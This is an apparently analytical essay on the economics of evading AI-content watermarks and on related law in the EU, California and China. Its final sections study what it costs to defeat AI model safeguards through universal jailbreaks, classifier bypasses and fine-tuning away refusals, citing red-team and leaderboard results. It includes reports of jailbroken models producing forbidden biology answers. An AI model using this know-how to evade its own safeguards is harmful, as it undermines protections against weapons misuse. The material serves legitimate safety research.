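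Platforms may be able to afford better checks if they don't check every picture. Suppose a platform receives 100 million pictures a day and a pixel-level check costs a hundredth of a cent. Checking them all would cost $10,000 a day. If only 2% reach 1,000 views, checking just those would cost $200 a day. Waiting until a picture reaches 1,000 views would also avoid delaying uploads. Some people would see a fake before its label appeared, but an evader who depends on a large audience would lose most of it.

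### A thousand pictures

Labels that evaders can easily avoid still change how the public sees unlabeled pictures. Suppose a platform shows 600 genuine photographs and 400 AI-made pictures, 20 of which are deceptive. The platform labels 300 harmless AI pictures whose makers left the metadata in place, but misses all 20 deceptive ones.

| | All 1,000 pictures | The 700 without a label |
|---|---|---|
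| AI-made | 400 (40%) | 100 (14%) |
| Deceptive | 20 (2%) | 20 (2.9%) |

Someone who assumed that every picture was a photograph would be right 60% of the time without labels, but labelling raises that to 86% for unlabelled pictures, so people have some reason to make the assumption. However, an unlabelled picture is more likely to be deceptive than a picture was before labelling, because the platform has labelled harmless pictures and left the deceptive ones unlabelled.

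The deceptive share falls only if the platform labels a larger proportion of the deceptive pictures than of all pictures. In this example, it would have to label at least seven of the 20. That would be hard, because the people behind deceptive pictures have the strongest reason to remove the metadata.

The platform hasn't created any new deceptive pictures, though. People who stay as cautious as before are no worse off, and they now know the origin of 300 more pictures. Labelling makes deception more effective only if people start to trust unlabelled pictures more.

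### Whether labels make people trust the rest

Psychologists have found that when a platform's fact-checks mark some false stories as false, people become more inclined to believe the false stories it missed. They call this the implied truth effect.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels do the same. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 invented posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants judged whether the events in the pictures had happened.

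Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labeled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabeled pictures by roughly 0.05. If half of viewers would otherwise believe an unlabeled picture, and belief follows a bell curve, the increase would bring that share to about 52%.

Applied to the 1,000 pictures, these figures suggest that the platform's labels slightly help the deceivers, because all 20 deceptive pictures gain credibility. If the platform labelled one deceptive picture in six, the credibility lost on that one would cancel the gains on the other five. The platform would therefore need to label at least four of the 20 to reduce their average credibility. These estimates are rough, since the participants were mostly young, knew they were in a study and saw labels on half the AI pictures.

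A larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, reached a similar conclusion from two experiments with 11,044 people. Labelling only some AI pictures made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. It also made people less willing to believe and share posts with labelled pictures, even when the posts were true.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 participants in the United States and the EU to judge the truth of 24 posts each, rather than the origin of their pictures. The posts combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-made pictures. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw every AI picture correctly labelled, and the last group saw one in three posts mislabelled.

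Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But the two groups with labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, both averaging 0.41 against the control group's 0.47 on a scale where zero means no ability to tell them apart. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the labels as a shortcut for deciding what was true. This mistake would make people more likely to believe a false new caption on a real photograph of an old flood, and AI labels couldn't prevent that because the photograph is real.

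Other experiments found less. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, saw no increase in trust in unlabelled headlines. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments with political pictures in which people learned from labels where the pictures came from, but the labels didn't change whether they thought the pictures true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures may affect people differently from text, but that wouldn't explain the second result, which also came from pictures. The studies also measured different things. There is fairly consistent evidence that people become more willing to take an unlabelled picture for a real photograph, though the one clear estimate of the effect is small. It is less certain whether they also become more willing to believe the claims that accompany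 the picture.

In the evader's decision, this false confidence slightly raises *v*, the value of a picture that passes. A label that people distrust also lowers *a*, the value of honest disclosure. Both changes make evasion more attractive, so a platform that introduces labels without checking for removal may lead more people to evade.

### Signing genuine pictures instead

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* (2023) argued for marking real photographs instead of fakes because of the danger of false confidence. Camera makers can sign pictures as people take them, but nobody can make every user of an open-weight model label the results. If people came to distrust unsigned pictures, an evader would have to forge a provenance record instead of just removing one.

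How well this works depends on how many genuine photographs are signed. In the example, 600 photographs and 100 AI pictures have no AI label. If 90% of the photographs are signed, only 160 pictures remain without any record, and 20 of them, or 12.5%, are deceptive. Readers would then have good reason to suspect an unsigned picture, although 60 of the 160 would still be genuine photographs. If half the photographs are signed, the deceptive share is only 5%. If only 0.22% are signed, the rate IPTC found on news sites, the share stays at 2.9%. Goedecke likewise objects that signing helps little until nearly everything is signed and platforms preserve the signatures.

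A single organization can get some of the benefit sooner. If a news agency signs all its pictures and says so publicly, an unsigned picture attributed to it is suspect, just as an unsigned e-mail is when a bank has promised to authenticate all its mail. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026) describes a broader shift from using C2PA to expose fakes to using it to prove that real footage is real, and gives Ukraine's public broadcaster as an example. YouTube already displays a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos with a suitable record. But if a platform strips the agency's signature, the agency's own pictures will look like fakes to anyone who checks them there.

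Signing can also create false confidence. Ziv (2026) warns in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that people may trust content too readily once something marks it as genuine. Horshack's pug image was harmless because nobody would mistake it for a news photograph. A convincing fake with the same signature could do more damage than an unsigned one, especially while some validators ignore revoked certificates. A camera will also sign a staged scene or a photograph of a screen.

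Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024), also expect propagandists to forge marks and use unmarked models. They still favour marking AI content because the extra trouble will probably reduce how much manipulative material ordinary users produce. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, likewise told 404 Media that easy removal was no reason to give up visible marks. A weak mark is enough for a platform to label pictures from users who won't spend a few seconds removing it, and it doesn't require honest photographers to buy new cameras.

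Some honest photographers also have good reasons not to sign. Masnick (2026) discusses an example from the human-rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. The filmmaker's editing software, which supports C2PA, asked for a name, e-mail address and country during installation, so the signed record might reveal who supplied the footage. C2PA calls on companies to let creators opt in to signing, and its standard allows some sensitive details to be removed, but the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products could override some of those protections. If news editors rejected all unsigned footage, the filmmaker would have to risk being identified to have the footage accepted.

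## Legal duties on providers and penalties for removal

Laws can discourage evasion by requiring AI companies to apply stronger marks and offer detectors, so that removing a mark takes more work, damages the content more or is easier to catch. They can also punish people who remove marks or sell removal tools. The European Union and California mostly put duties on companies, while China also bans removal itself.

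### What Article 50 asks of AI companies

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only as far as is technically feasible. The law also takes into account the type of content, the state of the art and the cost of implementation.

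The European Commission (2026) explains these terms in guidelines published on July 20. Robustness covers deliberate attacks as well as ordinary editing. But providers don't have to use a method that nobody has yet developed or put on the market, and the state of the art means accepted good practice, not the latest experiments. Feasibility doesn't depend on a provider's resources, so a small company can't excuse a weak mark by citing a lack of money or engineers. Cost matters mainly where a better mark would do little to help the public recognize AI content. For example, a car's navigation system can rely on metadata alone if its output can't leave the car. Source code and very short texts, such as image captions, don't need a mark.

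Article 50 bases a provider's duty on what good marks can already do, not on how hard they are to evade. If no text watermark in common use survives a 1.3-cent rewrite, a provider can comply using a watermark that doesn't survive one either. When a better watermark becomes standard practice, providers have to match it.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €60,000 for a start-up with €2 million. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text to comply with the law, and OpenAI, which had held back an earlier text watermark, announced a new one for the EU.

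The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave providers of older systems until December 2 to start marking, as Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026) explains. Without that deadline, an evader could have avoided marks by continuing to use an older system. By early December, authorities had had only a few days to enforce the full rule, too little time to show how often they will fine anyone. The European Commission's guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By November 5, the Commission was describing them as adopted and offering the translations on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

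Another part of Article 50 applies to some evaders directly. Anyone who uses AI professionally and publishes a deep fake, meaning realistic content that falsely appears authentic, must disclose that it is artificial. A business that passed off the flood picture as a photograph would probably break this rule whether or not it removed the watermark, but a private person who did it for fun would not. For text, the duty covers only writing that informs the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The 10,000 travel articles would probably need no label.

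### Two marks for most media, one for text

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on June 10. The Commission has since confirmed that the code is adequate, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies that sign it can expect regulators to focus on whether they keep its commitments, and may receive smaller fines.

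In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues ask signatories to put both signed metadata and a hidden watermark on audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs. Copied and pasted text can't carry metadata, so they ask only for a watermark, and only in passages longer than 200 tokens. In OpenAI's tests, the watermark detector missed about a fifth of unedited psychology passages of that length.

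Because pictures carry an additional watermark, a screenshot no longer removes every mark. An evader must also run a specialized remover, but only if the platform looks for the watermark. The Code only encourages signatories to work with platforms on detection and, if they run platforms themselves, to preserve metadata.

Signatories must make their marks withstand typical processing such as compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, repeated translation, and paraphrasing. None of the text watermarks that *VOW* compared remained reliably detectable after a strong model paraphrased the text, so signatories will have to rely heavily on the exception for what isn't technically feasible.

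The Code also aims at robustness against deliberate attacks, but its specific instruction is to assess how well the marks resist removal, copying and similar attacks. Signatories decide which attacks are plausible and, until recognized benchmarks exist, measure the results against their own benchmarks, so they have little reason to choose the hardest attack.

Forensic detectors, which look for AI content after it has been stripped of its marks, are optional because the experts did not consider them mature enough. A signatory can therefore comply without trying to recognize pictures that have lost both marks, which are what a successful evader publishes. When the Code appeared, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) raised the related problem that if someone strips a robust mark from a deep fake and spreads it online, it is unclear whether the provider, the platform or anyone else in the chain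 is liable.

Signatories have to offer a free detector, open to the public if the public may see the content. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Signatories can restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until more reliable methods emerge. This stops most evaders from testing their rewrites, but fewer readers can catch them. The European Commission would prefer detectors to run on people's own devices. A provider couldn't count the tests run there, so it couldn't enforce the query limits that Bontcheva and colleagues encourage.

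By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make it easier to use different companies' detectors together. One permitted method is a public signpost in the content that identifies which detector to use. The signpost would also reveal which watermark an evader needs to attack, and Bulychev and colleagues' removal method works best when the evader knows this. The Code requires safeguards against misuse and allows other methods, such as a shared service that sends each query to the right detector.

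The Code's rules on removal are narrower. Signatories may not supply or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. Their terms of use or documentation must forbid users from removing or tampering with metadata, except for legitimate purposes such as research. Providers of open-source systems only have to mention this as good practice. An evader who breaks the terms may lose their account, but the Code imposes no fine. It also binds only its signatories, so someone like Guillaume Meyer, who built Watermarks Remover, can avoid its rules by not signing. By contrast, section 1201 of the DMCA bans the trade in tools for breaking copy protection, no matter who sells them.

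### Testing for a minimum cost

The Code sets no minimum for the money, time or image quality that someone must lose to remove a mark. A regulator could try to set one by hiring testers to remove the marks from 1,000 pictures. It would then count how many pictures had no detectable mark and still looked real to human judges.

Suppose the testers spend $2,000 preparing their method and 10 cents on each of 1,000 pictures, and 400 pictures pass. Each success costs $2,100 ÷ 400 = $5.25. If an evader used the same method on a million pictures with the same success rate, each success would cost only about 26 cents, because the preparation cost is fixed. A legal minimum for the cost of evasion would therefore have to specify a batch size.

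The result, like any measurement of how hard a mark is to evade, would be only an upper bound, so it could show that a mark fails the standard but not that it passes. It would also go out of date as removal tools improved. The EU's AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's explanatory page on it, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. By contrast, Watermarks Remover appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement.

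A fixed minimum removal cost would also conflict with Article 50. If every available text watermark could be removed by a rewrite costing one cent, a regulator could not require a mark that costs ten cents to remove, because the law requires only what is feasible. It would be more practical for independent testers to publish the cheapest removal they achieved for each mark, along with the date, the batch size and the damage to the content. Platforms could then see which marks were worth checking for, and providers would have a reason to compete. The Code already allows signatories to invite outside experts to attack their marks, and encourages them to help establish public benchmarks.

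### California's wording

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers to put a hidden disclosure in the content their systems generate and to offer a free detector. SB 1000 changed the requirements on September 30, effective immediately. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but only to the extent technically feasible.

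This wording comes closer than the EU's to regulating how much effort evasion takes, but neither gives a figure. A court might have to decide whether a mark meets the standard if UnMarker can remove it for only about 12.5 cents. The provider could reply that no better mark exists.

*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (California State Senate, 2026) reports that the experts in charge of the EU Code's marking rules called those rules aligned with California's. If a provider can use the same marks in both places, an evader gains less by choosing where to generate a picture. SB 1000 ended an exemption for systems with no more than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), so small public generators now have to mark their pictures. Providers may limit access to their detectors to prevent misuse,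 but they may not demand more personal information than the law makes strictly necessary. This restriction could make it harder to require the log-ins that let providers count each person's tests.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will also require large platforms, from January 1, 2027, to look for standard provenance data, show users what they find and stop knowingly stripping it. Pictures uploaded by people who don't bother to take a screenshot first will then keep their signed records. The rule covers only data that follows a widely adopted standard, so a company's own hidden watermark may fall outside it.

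Also from 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly include ones that omit the required disclosure. From 2028, new models of camera and phone must by default embed a record of the device and the time. This should slowly raise the share of genuine photographs that have a record of origin. That share has to be high before a missing record can count as a warning.

The 2025 law sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. Only public authorities can sue to collect it. A single violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which could ruin a small company but is far below the EU's maximum for a large one. The duties apply to companies that make, license or host generators, run platforms, or make cameras, so a user who strips the mark from a picture doesn't breach them.

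### China's ban on removal

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on September 1, 2025. They require providers to put a label in each file's metadata and, for many services, a visible label on the content. They encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them, so the only hidden label every file must carry is the metadata label, which is the easiest kind to strip.

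Article 10 forbids any organization or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing these labels, or from providing tools or services for doing so. Unlike the European Code, it applies to everyone. Because it bans fabrication, a politician who had an AI label added to a genuine photograph could break the same rule as someone who removed one.

The Measures don't set a penalty, and HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* notes that they specify no liability. Article 13 leaves violations to the police and other authorities under existing laws, so an evader can't tell from the Measures what the penalty would be. Southern Metropolis Daily found dozens of removal tools on sale despite the ban, mostly for 1 to 10 yuan. Prices that low suggest that the sellers didn't expect large fines.

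The word "maliciously" protects people with harmless reasons for removing a label, but it also requires the authorities to show bad intent, which makes punishment less likely. China also lets a customer request content without a visible label after accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. A designer who needs a clean picture therefore doesn't have to buy a removal tool, and investigators can still find out who requested the picture.

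Article 10 also requires users to declare AI content when they publish it. This duty applies even when someone uses a tool that adds no label, in which case a ban on removing labels has no effect. The EU's rule on deep fakes imposes a similar duty on professional users.

### What a fine adds to each item

A fine adds to *L*, the evader's loss from getting caught. If the fine is $10,000 and the authorities impose it for one cleaned item in 10,000, the expected penalty is $1 per item, or 20 times what the content farm's article is worth. The travel contributor, who gained 4.5 cents per article by removing the mark, would give up even if the chance of a fine were one in 200,000.

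This calculation holds only if each item draws a separate fine. If the authorities fine the evader once for everything, the penalty per item shrinks as the batch grows. A content farm with a million articles would pay at most one cent per article, or a tenth of a cent on average if the chance of a fine were one in ten. California's daily penalty against providers may have a similar weakness, because the fine for a day of unmarked output could be the same however many pictures it contained. EU fines set as a percentage of turnover at least grow with the business.

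A fine also depends on someone noticing the evasion and on the authorities identifying who is responsible, bringing a case and collecting the money. The table multiplies hypothetical probabilities for these steps by a fine of $10,000 per item.

| Evader | Someone notices | Authorities identify the evader | They bring a case | They can collect | Expected fine per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered business | 20% | 90% | 0.1% | 100% | $1.80 |
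| Anonymous account | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 100% | $0.02 |
| Foreign propaganda office | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 0% | $0 |

With 4.5 cents at stake per article, the travel contributor would stop if trading as a registered business but continue if using an anonymous account. To deter the anonymous contributor as strongly as the business, the fine would have to be 90 times larger, or $900,000. Few people could pay that, so most of the increase would never be collected. Identifying more evaders would be more effective. If the authorities could trace 3% of anonymous accounts instead of 1%, the expected fine would rise to six cents and the contributor would stop. A website could help by verifying its contributors' identities, but this would also expose people with good reasons for anonymity, such as the documentary filmmaker with footage of corporate wrongdoing.

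Besides a fine, a registered business risks losing advertisers or being reported by an employee. A state propaganda office faces neither risk, and no fine will deter it while its government protects it. Section 1201 had similarly uneven effects. The makers of Yuzu settled with Nintendo, while the anonymous cracker voices38 carried on.

### Fining the people who sell removal tools

Authorities may find it easier to pursue a few sellers than thousands of users. Suppose a seller has 1,000 customers who each pay $1.40 for a removal tool. A one-in-ten chance of a $20,000 fine costs the seller $2,000 on average, which is more than the $1,400 it earns in sales. The seller must either stop or charge each customer about $2 more to cover the expected fine.

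Someone with a single picture might not pay $3.40. But a content farm that cleans 10,000 pictures with the tool would pay only 0.02 cents more for each, so the ban affects the farm only if sellers disappear altogether, which is unlikely while developers give removers away. A ban might discourage a developer who publishes under a real name, as Meyer did, but people who already had copies could keep sharing them.

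The EU Code covers tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" marks, but a language model that paraphrases an essay has many other purposes, and so do the general-purpose image models that Pleimling and colleagues used to remove watermarks. A ban on every tool capable of removing a mark would include ordinary editing software, while a ban on only the tools that sellers advertise for removal would leave evaders free to use that software instead.

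## Safeguards on AI models measured by the effort to defeat them

AI companies also try to stop their models from giving some kinds of help, such as advice on making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They train the models to refuse and run separate programs that monitor the conversation. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it gets past these safeguards on most harmful requests in a field. Evaluators can measure a safeguard by the time or money they need to find a universal jailbreak. For an attacker, that search is a fixed cost, and any mistakes the jailbreak causes in the model's answers are a quality loss.

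### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse, from 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for a later one. For the earlier model, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the later one required a new jailbreak. At an assumed $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to $1,400. The drop in the number of people able to do it probably matters more, since few people can develop a new jailbreak and almost anyone can look up a known weakness.

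Biology is among the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that defeating safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. Davies leads the Institute's red team, which tests models by attacking them. The Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It thinks the rest depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

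In spring 2026 the Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against misuse for hacking. Its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. This test and the earlier one covered different subjects, so the slight drop from seven hours to six doesn't show that safeguards have become weaker. If anything, the result suggests that strong protection has spread beyond biology.

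People can share a universal jailbreak as they would a cracked game. If 1,000 people used one that cost $1,400 to find, the cost would be $1.40 each. A game publisher can't change copies already sold, but an AI company can repair a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes the weakness and tests again. The company is also more likely to notice a jailbreak that many people share, so sharing lowers the cost per person but may make the jailbreak stop working sooner.

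### The cheapest model to defeat

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures safeguards by how many dollars it costs to defeat them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 against weapons-related and hacking requests. They combined known jailbreak techniques at random, then had experts choose the combinations. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one of five fields.

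| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about three in 1,000, so a longer search might succeed. The bound also holds only for this kind of search, because Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the Institute had defeated that model's hacking safeguards in six hours, or $1,200 at the rate assumed above. OpenAI's updates may explain some of that difference, but a skilled attacker with other methods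 may also pay far less than the bound.

An attacker who doesn't care which model helps will use the one with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for the task. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of defeating Grok 4.5's safeguards against hacking at $24. If Grok is good enough for the attacker's purpose, raising the cost for Claude from $14,000 to $100,000 won't stop them. An attacker who needs the most capable model has to pay the cost of defeating that model's safeguards.

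### What the defence costs honest users

Safeguards also use computing power and block some harmless requests. Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, which are programs trained to recognize harmful exchanges. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

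*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less computation. A very simple check monitors the model's internal signals while it writes and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and the answer together. The company paid outside testers for successful attacks on this system and several others. A weakness counted as serious if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

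| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the cost of running the older classifiers, not the model. If those classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the original system did, the final version adds about 0.8%. It refuses one request in 2,000. On a service with ten million requests a day, that is 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 at a rate of 0.38%. Some of the 5,000 refusals will be correct, so the number of honest requests refused is lower.

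The final version clearly saves computing, but the evidence that it is harder to defeat is weaker. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-stage version's rate, they would have turned up 1.7, so there is no real sign of improvement over that version. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody had found one for the two-stage version either, until experts outside the bounty programme did so with considerable effort and automated tools.

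Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported a stronger automated attack. On three protected models, it got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the company's latest classifier, so an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence here too.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at the $1.50 an hour assumed for UnMarker. According to OpenAI, its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59%. If those rates applied to independent attempts, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average instead of between two and three. The extra tries cost almost nothing, so they matter only if they make the attacker more likely to be noticed.

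### Accuracy after a jailbreak

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) showed that some jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate, much as removing a watermark can damage a picture. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another.

More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using the most effective way of asking for each jailbreak, as a careful attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% under the strongest attack, and versions that evaded the classifier better did not reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to count on lost accuracy when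 arguing that a model is safe to release.

The main tests used multiple-choice questions, and the losses were greater on questions that took more reasoning. In a preliminary test of a longer task that the model carried out by itself, the average loss was 40%. So a jailbreak may spoil a complicated project while barely affecting a factual answer. But this protection will probably shrink as models improve and their help becomes more dangerous.

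### Training safeguards away

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers and retrain it. Refusal training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge rather than removing that knowledge, so a small amount of further training, called fine-tuning, can undo it. Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by the number of training steps needed to undo it, where each step adjusts the model's parameters after it processes a batch of text. They also measure how many tokens of text an attacker needs and how much the computing costs.

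O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The researchers instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. A program searched the training documents for terms linked to biological threats, and in some versions a classifier reviewed part of what it found. The strictest filter removed just over 8% of the documents used in the main phase of training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

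The gain looks much smaller when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model. Those requirements may be a greater obstacle than the cost of computing, especially for someone working alone, but nobody has estimated what they would cost to meet.

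Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning larger models cost more, but even the largest, with three billion parameters, cost only $47–79.

Besides filtering a subject out of the training data, developers can train a model to be bad at it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical documents, then regularly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting some of them. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make a model with about one billion parameters predict such text as well as one trained on unfiltered data, compared with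 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

Defeating a safeguard can still be very cheap after the amount of retraining required rises twentyfold. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so 2.09 million tokens require about 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, that costs about four cents, up from a fifth of a cent. The figure leaves out preparation and failed attempts, and these are small models that had little medical knowledge to begin with. A larger model would cost more to retrain, but the twentyfold ratio alone doesn't show whether the cost would deter anyone.

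*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the durability O'Brien and colleagues measured came from incidental features of how the models' parameters were set, not from the missing knowledge. Its fine-tuning runs lasted only 293 steps, so they don't settle what happens over 10,000 steps, but they do show that testing with one standard attack can overstate a safeguard's durability.

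Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included the relevant passage. Another safeguard, added after training, made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

### When one success is enough

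A website can tolerate a few undetected machine-written articles if it stops most of them. A government can't apply that reasoning to biological attacks, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people, and the people a safeguard deters may not be the ones most likely to succeed.

Suppose 1,000 people consider asking a model for help with such an attack. Of these, 990 are curious or incompetent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The other ten are skilled and determined, and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance. A safeguard that deters all 990 and none of the ten stops 99% of the attempts but removes only about 1% of the risk.

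The evader's formula is also a poor guide to people like these. A contributor who earns 50 cents an article will give up over a few cents, but someone prepared to commit mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by a $1,400 bill. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to get past AI safeguards, and that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. These reports show intent, but not that the group could build such a weapon with a model's help.

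A safeguard can still hinder a determined attacker if defeating it takes skill or time rather than money. If only a few hundred people can find a new universal jailbreak, most terrorist groups won't include any of them. Those groups would have to recruit someone who can find one, buy a jailbreak from someone who might report them, or use a weaker model.

### Time to catch the attacker

Defenders of safeguards that can be defeated with enough effort reply that these only have to delay an attack until monitoring reveals it and the company closes the account. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the Institute's team sent one model thousands of automated prompts before it produced a forbidden answer. The owner of a hosted model can see that kind of traffic.

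The testers of Anthropic's final system averaged about 114 attempts an hour and took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at that pace, to find the only serious weakness. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the account closed, an attacker would have a 99% chance of completing ten attempts but only a 3% chance of completing 3,400. Even good monitoring has few chances to catch an attacker if anyone can defeat the safeguard in 10 minutes.

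Closing an account does little if the attacker can open another. In this example, an attacker would lose between three and four accounts on average over 3,400 attempts. Each American phone verification costs 26 cents, so replacing them would cost less than a dollar. The company therefore has to recognize the same person behind several accounts, or fix the weakness before the attacker can exploit it. It can also make accounts harder to replace. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive hacking and biology capabilities for trusted users, and an attacker would have to earn that trust again after each ban.

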